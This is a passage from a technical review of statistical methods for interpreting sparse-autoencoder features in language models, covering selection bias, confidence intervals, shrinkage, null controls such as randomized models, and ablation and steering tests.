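Splitting the data lets researchers choose features however they like. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, point out that the selection can be an informal exploration of the data, whereas many corrections require an exact selection rule. Interpretability researchers often make their final choice by reading explanations of the features, as Vetter and colleagues did, and no formula describes that judgement. However, if they revise the list after seeing results from the measurement half, they need new data to measure the revised list.

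### Cross-validation and separate prompt sets

Cross-validation lets every prompt contribute to both selection and measurement. A researcher could divide the 400 prompts into five groups of 80, select 20 features using four groups, measure those features' activation differences on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been used once for measurement.

The brain-imaging study *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* left out one participant at a time, and the positions of the selected voxel clusters varied between rounds. Lists of SAE features will probably vary more. In the example, any two of the five selections share three quarters of their prompts. If no feature truly differed, their lists of 20 would still have only three or four features in common, because small changes in the noise reorder the top of the ranking. The average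 over the five rounds therefore estimates how large a difference the selection procedure's chosen features typically have on new prompts, not how large it is for any particular list. The five results are also not independent, so their spread does not give a reliable standard error.

In brain imaging, a localizer is a separate scan used only to find a region. Kriegeskorte and colleagues accepted localizers as a way to get independent estimates. Data from an earlier study can serve the same purpose. *Brain networks underlying the processing of sound symbolism related to softness perception* took the coordinates of peak activity from the research group's previous experiment and measured the response at those points in a new dataset.

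The counterpart for a language model is a separate set of prompts. A researcher could select features on 400 generated prompts and measure them on 400 from another source, which keeps the standard error at 0.10s. If the second set elicits the behaviour in a different way, the comparison also tests whether the difference carries over to the new prompts. But if the difference then disappears, the feature may have been a false positive or may respond only to the first kind of text.

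### Correcting for having passed a threshold

Conditional estimators reuse the original data. For any true difference, we can calculate how much a threshold inflates the average reported difference. The conditional estimate is the true difference for which that inflated average equals the observed value. Benjamini and Meir derive it by maximum likelihood, which gives the same answer when the noise is normal with a known standard error.

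Suppose a researcher reports only features whose difference exceeds 0.40s in either direction. Correcting for this selection shrinks an observed difference of 0.60s only to 0.59s, because the feature probably would have passed the threshold without noise. The same correction shrinks a difference of 0.45s to 0.29s, and one of 0.41s to 0.05s. The corrected estimate is therefore unstable near the threshold, where a change of 0.04s in the observed difference, less than half a standard error, can move the estimate by 0.24s.

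Benjamini and Meir tested the method on 200 artificial datasets modelled on a brain-imaging study of loss aversion. The typical bias in the selected correlations fell from about 0.28 to 0.175, and the typical mean squared error from 0.13 to 0.08. Much of the bias remained, and they also recommend reporting confidence intervals. In other simulations, splitting the data almost eliminated the bias, but the estimates varied so much that their mean squared error was higher for all but the weakest correlations.

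Resampling can also estimate the bias. Davenport and Nichols (2019) developed a resampling correction for the peaks of brain maps. For features, a bootstrap version would find the top feature in each resampled dataset and subtract its difference in the original data from its difference in the resampled data. The average gap over many resamples estimates the inflation. The correction is incomplete when the original ranking is mostly noise. If no feature truly differed, it would reduce the top feature's expected difference from 0.41s to about 0.12s instead of zero.

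### Confidence intervals for selected features

In 2005 Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed intervals that control the false coverage rate, the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true value. If a researcher selects R of m features and accepts a rate of q, each interval has the confidence level

1 − q × R/m

For 20 of 32,768 features and q = 5%, the confidence level is 99.997%, and each interval is ±0.42s around the observed difference. For 200 features, it is ±0.36s. If the researcher selected the features with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at the same q, none of the intervals will include zero. But the intervals are still centred on the inflated estimates. Splitting the data achieves the same 5% rate with ordinary intervals of ±0.28s around unbiased estimates, but finds fewer of the real differences.

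Statisticians have recently paid particular attention to the "winner", the candidate with the largest observed value. In simulations by Neufeld and colleagues, ordinary 90% intervals contained the winner's true value less than 1% of the time when no candidate had a real effect, and 89% of the time when the effects were strong. In another simulation, one candidate had a true effect of four standard errors and the rest had none. Nominal 90% Bonferroni intervals contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when a candidate with no effect won.

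Neufeld and colleagues therefore prefer conditional coverage, which requires the interval to be reliable whichever candidate wins. They acknowledge that others find overall coverage sufficient. One way to achieve conditional coverage is to treat the winner's value as a draw from a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's value. If the top feature has a difference of 0.45s and the runner-up 0.30s, the 95% interval runs from 0.17s to 0.65s. If the runner-up has 0.44s, the interval runs from −3.2s to 0.55s, which is too wide to be useful. Such near ties are common in large dictionaries. With 32,768 features and no true differences, the average gap between the top two is only about 0.02s.

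A p-value for the winner has the same weakness. If the winner has no true difference and the tests are independent, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the runner-up's p-value, so dividing the smallest p-value by the second smallest gives a valid test. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) also uses this test to construct confidence bounds. With differences of 0.45s and 0.44s, the ratio is about 0.63. It can be this high even when both features have large true differences, for instance because the SAE has split one concept between them. Conditioning on a fixed threshold avoids this problem, since the runner-up's value no longer matters.

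Other methods give up conditional coverage to get narrower intervals. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) corrects only for candidates that could plausibly have been selected, and covers both the winner and the set of all effects above a threshold. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) requires only a bound on how large the errors are likely to be, and extends to the top k candidates, which is closer to what interpretability researchers report. A hybrid method described in *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) uses the conditional interval when the signal is strong and a simultaneous one otherwise.

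Data thinning splits each estimate instead of the prompts. For a feature whose observed difference is Y, with standard error σ, the researcher draws random noise with standard deviation σ/2, adds it to Y/2 to get a value for selection, and subtracts it from Y/2 to get a value for measurement. If Y is normal and σ is known, the two values are independent. Doubling the second gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 0.14s, the same as splitting the prompts in half. Thinning is therefore mainly useful when only the summary differences are available. For correlated features, the added noise must have the same correlations as the original noise. Thinning also does not work on individual yes-or-no values, such as whether a feature fired on a prompt.

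### Shrinkage and Tweedie's formula

Shrinkage uses the differences of all the features to judge how much of a large one is likely to be noise. Suppose the true differences are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05s, and the standard error is 0.1s. The best estimate of a true difference is then the observed difference multiplied by

0.05² / (0.05² + 0.1²) = 0.2

An observed difference of 0.45s shrinks to 0.09s. If the assumed distribution is correct, no further adjustment for selection is necessary, because 0.09s is the average true difference among all features with an observed difference of 0.45s. The researcher can estimate the variance of the true differences by subtracting the noise variance (0.01s²) from the variance of the observed differences (0.0125s²).

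Tweedie's formula does the same without assuming a shape for the distribution of true differences. Let z be the observed difference in standard errors, and p(z) the density of observed values across all features. If the noise is normal, the average true difference among features with the value z is

z + d/dz log p(z)

The second term is the slope of the logarithm of the density. In the upper tail, larger values are rarer, so the slope is negative and lowers the estimate. In the normal example, the observed values have a variance of 1.25, so the slope is −z/1.25 and the formula again gives 0.2z. According to *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), Robbins first reported the formula in 1956. Forde and colleagues describe its use in genetics, where researchers estimate the density by counting the observed values in bins of equal width. Forde and colleagues contrast it with conditional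 estimators, which correct each variant separately.

A normal distribution is a poor assumption if most true differences are zero and a few are large. Suppose 99% of features have no true difference, and the true differences of the other 1% have a standard deviation of 0.5s. The standard deviation across all features is still 0.05s, so a researcher who assumes a normal distribution will again multiply every difference by 0.2. But a feature with an observed difference of 0.45s has a 97% chance of being among the 1% with a true difference, and its expected true difference is 0.42s. The table compares the resulting estimates with the conditional estimate for a threshold of 0.40s.

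| Observed difference | Conditional estimate | Shrinkage, normal distribution | Shrinkage, 1% of features differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20s | Not selected | 0.04s | 0.00s |
| 0.30s | Not selected | 0.06s | 0.04s |
| 0.41s | 0.05s | 0.08s | 0.34s |
| 0.45s | 0.29s | 0.09s | 0.42s |
| 0.60s | 0.59s | 0.12s | 0.58s |

The normal assumption shrinks the large differences far too much and the small ones too little. *Effect-Size Estimation Using Semiparametric Hierarchical Mixture Models in Disease-Association Studies* avoids this for voxels by multiplying the probability that an effect is real by its expected size if real. The last column of the table uses the same calculation.

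Tweedie's formula can also adapt to such a mixture, but it needs enough features in the tail to estimate the slope. About 60 features would have an observed increase above 0.45s in the mixture example, but only about one would in the purely normal example, so the estimate in the normal example would depend heavily on the curve the researcher chose to fit. Rarely active features are also a problem because their noise is not normal. A researcher should remove them before applying the formula, or estimate their differences on new prompts.

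### When a second dataset is too expensive

Nichols's objection to the cost of separate experiments is partly justified, because a larger single experiment detects more true differences. Suppose a researcher has 800 prompts. Testing every feature on all of them with a Bonferroni correction detects a true difference of 0.5s about 99% of the time, while selecting 20 features on one half and testing them on the other detects it 92% of the time. The single experiment would also measure this difference with almost no bias. But for a true difference of 0.3s, the estimates that passed the test would average 0.38s, so weaker effects still need a separate measurement or a correction for this bias.

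New prompts for a language model are usually easy to produce, but examples of a rare behaviour can be hard to collect. If a behaviour appears in only one answer in 1,000, finding another 200 examples means sampling and grading about 200,000 answers. Each human label costs money, and a researcher studying recorded incidents cannot create more incidents.

In those cases, it makes sense to select features on generated text and keep the scarce examples for measurement. Suppose there are 40 recorded incidents and 2,000 ordinary transcripts. Measuring on half of each set gives a standard error of 0.23s, while measuring on all of them gives 0.16s. However, the generated text may not resemble the incidents closely enough to identify the relevant features. If no suitable substitute exists, shrinkage or a conditional estimate is better than reporting the raw difference. In the discussion with Kriegeskorte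 and colleagues, Lindquist similarly noted that some bias is usually acceptable if it makes an estimate less variable, but thought that better unbiased estimates were available for brain imaging.

### Held-out tests of hypotheses from SAE features

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, built held-out data into their method from the start. They look for properties of a text that predict an outcome, such as which of two headlines for the same article gets more clicks. Their SAE takes embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent whole texts, so each feature has one activation per text. The method has four steps:

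1. Train the SAE, using a validation set to choose its settings.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the features, and increase a penalty on the coefficients until exactly 20 features remain.
3. Have a language model describe each feature from ten texts with high activation and ten with low activation. Generate several descriptions and keep the one that best predicts the feature's activation on other texts.
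4. Have a second language model mark which held-out texts fit each description, and test all 20 descriptions together in a new regression.

For the headlines, Movva and colleagues used 8,800 examples for training and 1,000 for validation, and held out 4,400 to give the final test enough power. They also held out 10,000 restaurant reviews and 12,000 US Congress speeches. The final test requires p below 0.0025, the Bonferroni threshold for 20 hypotheses.

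Across the three datasets, 45 of the 60 hypotheses passed, 15 of 20 in each. If none of the 60 had been related to the outcome, the expected number of passes would have been 0.15. The three competing methods produced totals of 24, 23 and 20 significant hypotheses. The 15 hypotheses that failed could still be true, because the regression tests whether each description adds information beyond the other 19. A description can also fail because it captures its feature poorly, even if the feature predicts the outcome.

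The study reports effect sizes from the held-out data, which removes the inflation caused by selecting among features. For example, headlines that mention surprise or shock had a click-related score 0.16 higher than those that don't. But the results table lists only the hypotheses that passed the final test. This is a second selection, so the effects that passed narrowly are probably still somewhat exaggerated.

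Features that merely track another property of the texts, such as length, will still pass a held-out test. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses this in the second step by selecting features that predict the outcome after accounting for other text properties the researcher specifies.

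## Running the same pipeline where there is nothing to find

Held-out data and multiple-testing corrections each protect against a known source of error. A null control can also expose errors nobody anticipated, because the researcher runs the full analysis on data known to lack the effect and checks whether it appears anyway. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did this by replacing their brain data with random numbers. The best-known example is an fMRI study of a dead salmon.

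### The dead salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon through an ordinary fMRI experiment, described in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* and first presented as a conference poster in 2009. They showed the fish 48 photographs of people in social situations, in blocks of four separated by rest, and asked it to judge what each person was feeling. They then compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest.

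With a threshold of p below 0.001 and a minimum of three neighbouring voxels, the analysis found an active cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the brain cavity and a smaller one in the spinal column. About 130 of the 130,000 voxels in a typical image would pass the p-value threshold by chance, and requiring neighbours gave little protection because the researchers had blurred the image. No voxels remained when they controlled either the false discovery rate or the familywise error rate at 5%, or even at 25%.

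Most researchers already used such corrections. In 2008, 193 of 260 fMRI studies in *NeuroImage* used them, though only 9 of 42 researchers at one poster session did. Bennett told Live Science that the aim was to persuade the remaining minority to use them (*Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*).

The salmon scan showed that uncorrected thresholds can fail, but one clean result after correction is weak evidence that the correction holds the error rate at 5%. A dead fish also lacks the heartbeat, breathing and spontaneous brain activity that add noise to human scans. The failure of cluster-size thresholds became clear only after Eklund and colleagues ran millions of analyses using scans of resting people as null data.

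### A language model with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with BERT, an early language model, after setting its weights to random values. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model, averaged the activations over tokens, and reduced each layer's averages to principal components, the directions along which they vary most. They correlated every component in every layer with whether the review was positive or negative. Some correlations in this untrained model had p-values below 0.05.

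The paper left out any correction on purpose, and expects that Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg would remove these results. In the harder cases, an effect is well above chance but no larger than in a randomized network. To look for such cases, the researchers trained probes, simple models that predict a property from a layer's activations. They compared the probe's score on the trained model with its scores on 100 randomized copies, using the p-value

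(1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of copies)

With 100 copies, this cannot fall below 0.0099.

For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the randomized copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from the copies. A third test used the activations of Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places. Its randomized copies kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and about 38% after passing through the random layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than that.

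These effects are real differences rather than sampling noise, so multiple-testing corrections cannot remove them. A model with random weights still gives each word its own vector, and positive and negative reviews use different words, so their average activations differ. With enough reviews, some correlations in the first demonstration would probably remain significant after Bonferroni correction too.

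Failing to beat a randomized network does not make a result false, either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the layers that failed the test for parts of speech still contain part-of-speech information. Much of it was already in the token embeddings, but the test measures only what training added.

### Controls for a feature ranking

Researchers can build several null controls for a ranking of SAE features. Each removes a different possible cause of the observed differences.

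| Control | What stays the same | What a similar result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled condition labels | Prompts, model and SAE | Sampling noise can explain the list |
| Two halves of one condition | Model and SAE | Differences unrelated to the behaviour can explain the list |
| Random directions in place of the SAE's | Prompts and model | The SAE's directions suit this contrast no better than arbitrary ones |
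| Randomly initialized model | Prompts and model architecture | Differences between the texts can explain the list without any learning by the model |
| SAE with random parts | Prompts and model | The contrast does not depend on what those parts would have learned |

Randomly splitting the 200 prompts with the behaviour into two groups mainly measures sampling noise, much as shuffling labels does, but the noise is larger because the groups are smaller. Splitting them by source or template also measures how strongly features respond to wording. When the contrast is between two fine-tuned models, as in the study by Vetter and colleagues, the equivalent control compares two reference models trained on the same sound advice with different random seeds.

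Even along a random direction, average activations can truly differ between two conditions. Suppose that the two averages are 3s apart in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the number in Gemma-2-2B, and that activations have a standard deviation of s in every direction. The true difference along a random direction is typically about 3s/√2,304, or 0.06s. But among 32,768 random directions, the largest difference will be about 4.1 times that, or 0.26s. This difference would also appear on held-out prompts, even though nobody had trained the direction to represent anything.

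If the control is a randomly initialized model, the researcher has to train a new SAE on it. The new SAE's features have no counterparts in the original SAE, so the researcher must compare the two lists of features as wholes, for instance by counting how many in each pass a threshold.

### Estimating the false discovery rate from shuffled labels

Shuffled labels also give an estimate of how many features on a list are false positives:

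1. Fix a threshold, such as p below 0.0012 (a difference of about 3.2 standard errors), and count the features that pass with the real labels. Suppose there are 200.
2. Shuffle the labels among independent prompts or templates, repeat the analysis and count again.
3. Repeat the second step many times and take the average. Suppose it is 40.

The estimated false discovery rate is 40/200, or 20%, so about 40 of the 200 features are probably false positives. The threshold must stay fixed, because a rule that keeps the top 200 will return 200 features whatever the labels are.

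The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses a theoretical count in the same comparison. For 32,768 features and a threshold of 0.0012, the number expected to pass by chance is also about 40. If only a quarter of the features ever fired, shuffling would give an average of about ten, and the estimate would fall to 5%. The shuffled count also remains usable when rare firing makes t-test p-values inaccurate. The shuffled count is slightly too high when many features truly differ, because those features cannot be false positives. If 10% of features truly differed, the expected number of false positives would be closer to 36 than 40.

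Researchers should report the spread of the shuffled counts as well as their average, because features that share noise tend to pass together. An average of 40 could mean roughly 40 false positives in every shuffle, or 400 in one shuffle out of ten and none in the others.

The same control can test the step in which researchers read explanations to choose relevant features. A researcher could mix the features found with the real labels and those found with shuffled labels, then have someone pick the relevant ones without knowing which list each came from. If that person picks almost as many from the shuffled list, a plausible explanation is little evidence that a feature differs between the groups.

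### SAEs trained on random transformers

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) examined whether explanations of SAE features are better for trained models than for random ones. The researchers trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model explained 100 features from each SAE, then used each explanation to judge whether marked tokens in other texts activated the feature.

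The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and differed more in small models. As a further control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, so a word never had the same representation twice. Scores fell to near chance. Accurate explanations therefore required consistent input but not a trained model.

The trained and random models still had different kinds of features. In the trained models, features in later layers had their activation spread over more distinct tokens than features in earlier layers. In the random models, features at every depth tended to respond to one or a few tokens.

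In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argued that single-token features explain why trained and random models score similarly, because "activates on this token" is the easiest kind of explanation to check. Another blamed the evaluation method and expected features from trained models to be much better. The discussion also quotes a control that Anthropic ran in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of the resulting features were single-token features, and the researchers could not find convincing explanations for the others. These replies are compatible with the position of Heap and colleagues, who claim only that average explanation scores do not reveal anything extra that SAEs may learn from trained models.

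Single-token features are a particular problem for rankings by activation difference. If flattering answers contain the word "brilliant" more often than neutral ones, a feature that activates on that word in a random transformer will show a real activation difference, pass a test on held-out prompts and have an accurate explanation.

### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained language model and restricted what the SAE could learn. One version froze the decoder, so the feature directions stayed random. Another froze the encoder, so which inputs activated each feature was largely left to chance. A "soft-frozen" version let the decoder directions move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

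The table shows results averaged over three seeds for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance is the share of variation in the model's activations that the SAE reproduces. The probing test selects the feature whose mean activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, then uses that feature to classify texts by whether they contain the concept. Guessing would score 0.50. The editing test measures whether changing features can change the model's answer about one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing its answers about others.

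| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs in probing (0.69 against 0.72), editing (0.73 against 0.72) and explanation accuracy (0.87 against 0.90). But the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline does well on every test. Because of the winner's curse, taking the best of several noisy baselines also favours them slightly.

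The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other chosen direction, whereas a random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.02 to that chosen direction. The encoder could also learn when each feature should fire.

The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for rankings by activation difference because the encoder determines the activations. Its probing score of 0.64 is well below the trained SAE's 0.72, but it achieves over 60% of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. A feature selected from a dictionary of 73,728 largely random activation patterns can therefore identify a concept moderately well. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to the size of the dictionary, since some of its many features will happen to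 correlate with any concept.

Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons with a baseline, higher probing scores in 21 and higher editing scores in 20. Three seeds give little statistical power, so the other 19 probing and editing comparisons do not establish that the SAEs and baselines were equally good. In a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, another type of SAE scored 0.81 in probing, compared with 0.74 for its best baseline.

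The probing test is also imprecise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran it five times on one unchanged SAE and calculated that two single-run scores must differ by about 0.035 before the gap is reliable. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller than that. Averaging over three seeds lowers the threshold, but Korznikov and colleagues also found no significant difference in their tests. A newer version of the benchmark uses 113 datasets instead of five and can reliably detect a difference of 0.004, so it would be better for comparing trained SAEs with random baselines. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs.

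### Why passing a control does not identify a feature

Each control rules out one alternative explanation and leaves others open. Suppose flattering answers in a dataset are also more formal than neutral ones. A feature that tracks formal tone rather than flattery could then show a larger activation difference than shuffled labels produce, have no equivalent in a random transformer, and outperform every feature of an SAE with random parts.

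*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- **Estimation error:** the result depends on the sample, the random seed or the settings, or the researcher omitted a correction.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the model poorly.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
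- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** a researcher measures one thing and draws a conclusion about another, for instance by treating the fact that a probe can detect a concept as evidence that the network computes it.

The correlations in the random BERT reflect both estimation error and a mismatch. Ordinary statistical methods deal with the estimation error, and null controls can expose much of the mismatch.

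An SAE can be misspecified even when it appears to work well. Korznikov and colleagues trained four types of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, whose firing rates varied widely. All four reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among those that fired most often. A selected SAE feature may therefore show a real difference in activation without matching any single feature that generated the data.

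*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates non-identifiability with a small network in which two components both copy the input, and the output is on if either component is on. Removing either one leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so an explanation that mentions only the first component fits as well as one that mentions only the second. A researcher can resolve the ambiguity by switching on each component separately while the input is off. The output comes on in both cases, whereas each single-component explanation predicts that it comes on only for the component it mentions.

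## Testing what a selected feature responds to and what it changes

Suppose a feature is more active on flattering answers than on neutral ones, and the difference reappears in every held-out sample. The feature may respond to flattery or only to the word "brilliant", and the model might flatter just as much without the feature. A researcher can test what the feature responds to by editing the text and measuring the feature's activation, and can test what it changes by editing that activation and measuring the model's output.

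### Inserting a few tokens

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma and colleagues tested features that researchers would normally label as reasoning features based on an activation contrast. They compared 1,000 texts that work through a problem step by step with 1,000 general web texts, all cut into 64-token pieces, and kept the 100 features with the largest Cohen's d. They repeated this for 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset.

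In the 14 main combinations, the top 100 features had an average d between 0.68 and 1.04. With 1,000 independent texts per condition, chance alone would produce a maximum d of only about 0.18 among 16,384 features. Sampling noise therefore explains little of these differences, and most of them would reappear on new texts from the same sources.

If a feature responds to reasoning itself, a few stray words should not activate it. For each feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which it was most active, inserted three of them into web text, and measured the change in activation. They also inserted short sequences of tokens, and tokens with the words that usually precede them. They classified each feature by the largest increase from any of these methods.

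Inserting tokens raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features by at least 0.2 standard deviations, depending on the combination. Many of these increases were small. In the main combinations, 23% to 66% of features rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations, which is comparable to the original difference between reasoning and web text. A feature with an original difference of 0.9 that rises by only 0.25 probably responds to something besides those tokens. Taking the largest of several increases also biases the result upward, which matters most for features near the 0.2 cutoff.

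For the features that did not respond to inserted tokens, Ma and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, search for counterexamples:

1. Gemini reads texts on which the feature is highly active and guesses which pattern it detects.
2. It writes text that has this pattern but contains no reasoning. The text counts as a false positive if the feature's activation exceeds half of its maximum on the original reasoning texts.
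3. It paraphrases the reasoning texts on which the feature was most active, keeping the reasoning but changing the wording. A paraphrase counts as a false negative if the activation stays below 5% of that maximum.
4. It repeats these steps up to ten times, stopping early once it has three counterexamples of each kind.

Gemini then classified each feature using all the evidence. It classified none of the 248 features as a genuine reasoning feature, with high confidence in 236 cases. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

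### Why sparsity may favour simple cues

Ma and colleagues argue that SAEs tend to produce such features because of the penalty that keeps most feature activations at zero. They treat the language model's activation on a reasoning text as the sum of two parts. One is a cue, such as the effect of the word "wait", that always lies along the same direction. The other varies from text to text and is spread over many directions, because people can phrase and arrange the same reasoning in many ways.

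Suppose the dictionary contains each of these directions, all at right angles to one another. For an activation h along one direction, the SAE chooses the z that minimizes

(h − z)² + λ|z|

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The solution moves h towards zero by λ/2, and sets z to exactly zero if h is smaller than that. With λ = 0.5, a cue of size 1 keeps an activation of 0.75, or 56% of its squared size. Now let the varying part have the same average squared size as the cue, spread evenly over 100 directions. Its typical size along each direction is 0.1, well below the cutoff of 0.25, so only about one direction in 80 has a nonzero activation. Together these activations keep about 0.2% of the squared size of the varying part.

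Ma and colleagues prove that this share is at most

√(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u

where u is the cutoff divided by the typical size along one direction. In the example u is 2.5 and the limit is 1.4%. If the same variation were spread over only 16 directions, u would be 1 and the SAE would keep about 15%. They prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of active features.

The argument assumes that the varying part of reasoning averages zero along every direction, so the cue is the only thing that all reasoning texts have in common. If reasoning also had a stable direction, the SAE would keep it for the same reason it keeps the cue. The theorem therefore describes how an SAE could miss reasoning, but it cannot establish that real models represent reasoning in this scattered way. Ma and colleagues use it to motivate their experiments.

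### How strict the definition is

Ma and colleagues call a feature genuine only if it is much more active on reasoning than on other text, stays inactive on non-reasoning text that contains typical reasoning phrases, and stays active when the reasoning is reworded.

These are reasonable conditions for some uses. A developer who monitors a feature to detect when a model is reasoning would want it to work even when the model doesn't use phrases like "Let's break down". But the procedure searches for worst cases, so a feature that correctly classified 95% of ordinary texts could still fail. Gemini has up to ten rounds to find three exceptions of each kind, and it receives the feature's activation on each attempt. To interpret a result of zero out of 248, we would also need to know how often the procedure accepts a feature that does track an abstract property, because a long enough search might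 reject every feature in the dictionary.

The definition also relies on activations measured while the models read existing texts, so a feature that becomes active only when a model works out its own answer could have ranked low in the contrast. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features selected by activation, and allow that information about reasoning may be spread over many features. Their results are strong evidence against inferring that a feature represents reasoning because it is more active on reasoning texts, but much weaker evidence that SAEs contain no information about reasoning.

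Ma and colleagues also ran a small test of what the features change. They steered Gemma-3-12B with each of the top three features, adding the feature's direction to the model's activations at twice the feature's maximum activation. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The first two drops are large, although the paper describes the changes as minimal or harmful. The drops are also hard to interpret, because steering this strong could disrupt a model whatever the feature represents. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and an accuracy of 13.6% suggests that the steered model often gave no usable answer.

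### Removing a feature's contribution

Ablation is usually gentler than steering, because it only takes away what is already there. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used ablation to check features that researchers would ordinarily label by the text on which they fire. The study trained SAEs on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and divided 1,200 passages from Wikipedia into three separate parts:

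1. The first 60% served to train the SAEs.
2. The next 20% served to label each feature with a "concept", the next token that became most common, relative to its usual frequency, when the feature fired. The study kept the 150 features per layer with the greatest enrichment.
3. The last 20% served to test whether ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting that token than at predicting others.

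A feature counted as supported if the difference in the third step exceeded 1.96 standard errors. The study matched each feature with up to three control features from the same layer that had similar firing rates and activation strengths but different concepts. Ablation supported 45% of the 405 testable features, compared with 0.5% of the controls.

The enrichment score is therefore informative about what a feature does, because the controls were just as active. The control rate of 0.5% slightly understates how often controls pass, since a majority of a feature's controls had to pass. With one control per feature, the rate was 2%, close to the 2.5% expected by chance. Higher-ranked features did only slightly better, with ablation supporting 55% of the ten most enriched features in each layer.

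The original selection contained 600 features, but for 191 of them the concept was too rare in the last part of the data to test. Of these, 118 had the same concept, the token "send" in the name "Townsend", which appeared 140 times in a single article and never in the test data. The association for these 118 features therefore depends on one document. Counting all 191 as unsupported would reduce the success rate to 31%.

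A feature can also fail because the test is insensitive. To check this, the study used the model's gradients to calculate directions that should affect each concept, then ablated them. In Pythia-160M, the test detected the effects of 90% of these directions but supported 40% of the selected features. Insensitivity to strong effects therefore explains few of the failures, though the test could still have missed weak effects. In Pythia-410M, ablating these directions often had the opposite of the intended effect, so they could not serve as a check.

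The result also depends on the intervention. Activating a feature where it was normally silent supported 65% of the 405, and 30% passed neither test. The activation test had no matched controls, so part of its higher rate may reflect a general effect of adding directions. The researchers fixed the main analysis in advance but changed several parts after a first run. That run gave 46%, against 7% for controls, so the changes mainly affected the control rate.

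### Why activation data do not determine an intervention's effect

Most of these failures would occur even with unlimited data. Guo and colleagues illustrate why with two quantities that always have the same value. Suppose two features are always equally active, but the model's output depends only on the second. A regression of the output on the first feature gives a slope of 1, but changing the first feature alone does not change the output. If the output depended only on the first feature, the data would be identical, but changing that feature would change the output by the same amount. No score computed from these activations and outputs can distinguish the two cases.

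In general, observed activations and outputs do not determine the effect of steering along a direction in which the activations do not vary. We can add a term to any smooth function from activations to outputs that is zero on all the observed activations but changes along that direction. Every correlation, mean difference and regression coefficient stays the same, while the effect of steering in that direction can take any value. The activations on n prompts differ along at most n − 1 directions. Guo and colleagues grouped prompts by answer and length, with at most 11 prompts per group, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions that a group covered.

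This proof does not make activation differences useless as a guide. It allows for any smooth function, including ones that no trained model would compute, and more varied prompts would cover more directions. But the effect of an intervention has to come from the model itself. A researcher can perform the intervention, or calculate the gradient, which tells how much the output would change for a tiny change in each activation. The predicted effect is

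average over prompts of (change in activations) · (gradient)

where the dot multiplies the two lists of numbers position by position and adds the results. One backward pass through the model per prompt provides the gradient for every feature at once.

Guo and colleagues compared this prediction with a probe's, where the probe is a regression of the output on a feature's activity at the last token. They identified three reasons why the two predictions differ. The regression's slope across prompts can differ from the model's sensitivity at each prompt. Other activations may vary with the feature, including those at tokens the probe does not read. The amount that an ablation removes can also vary with the model's sensitivity.

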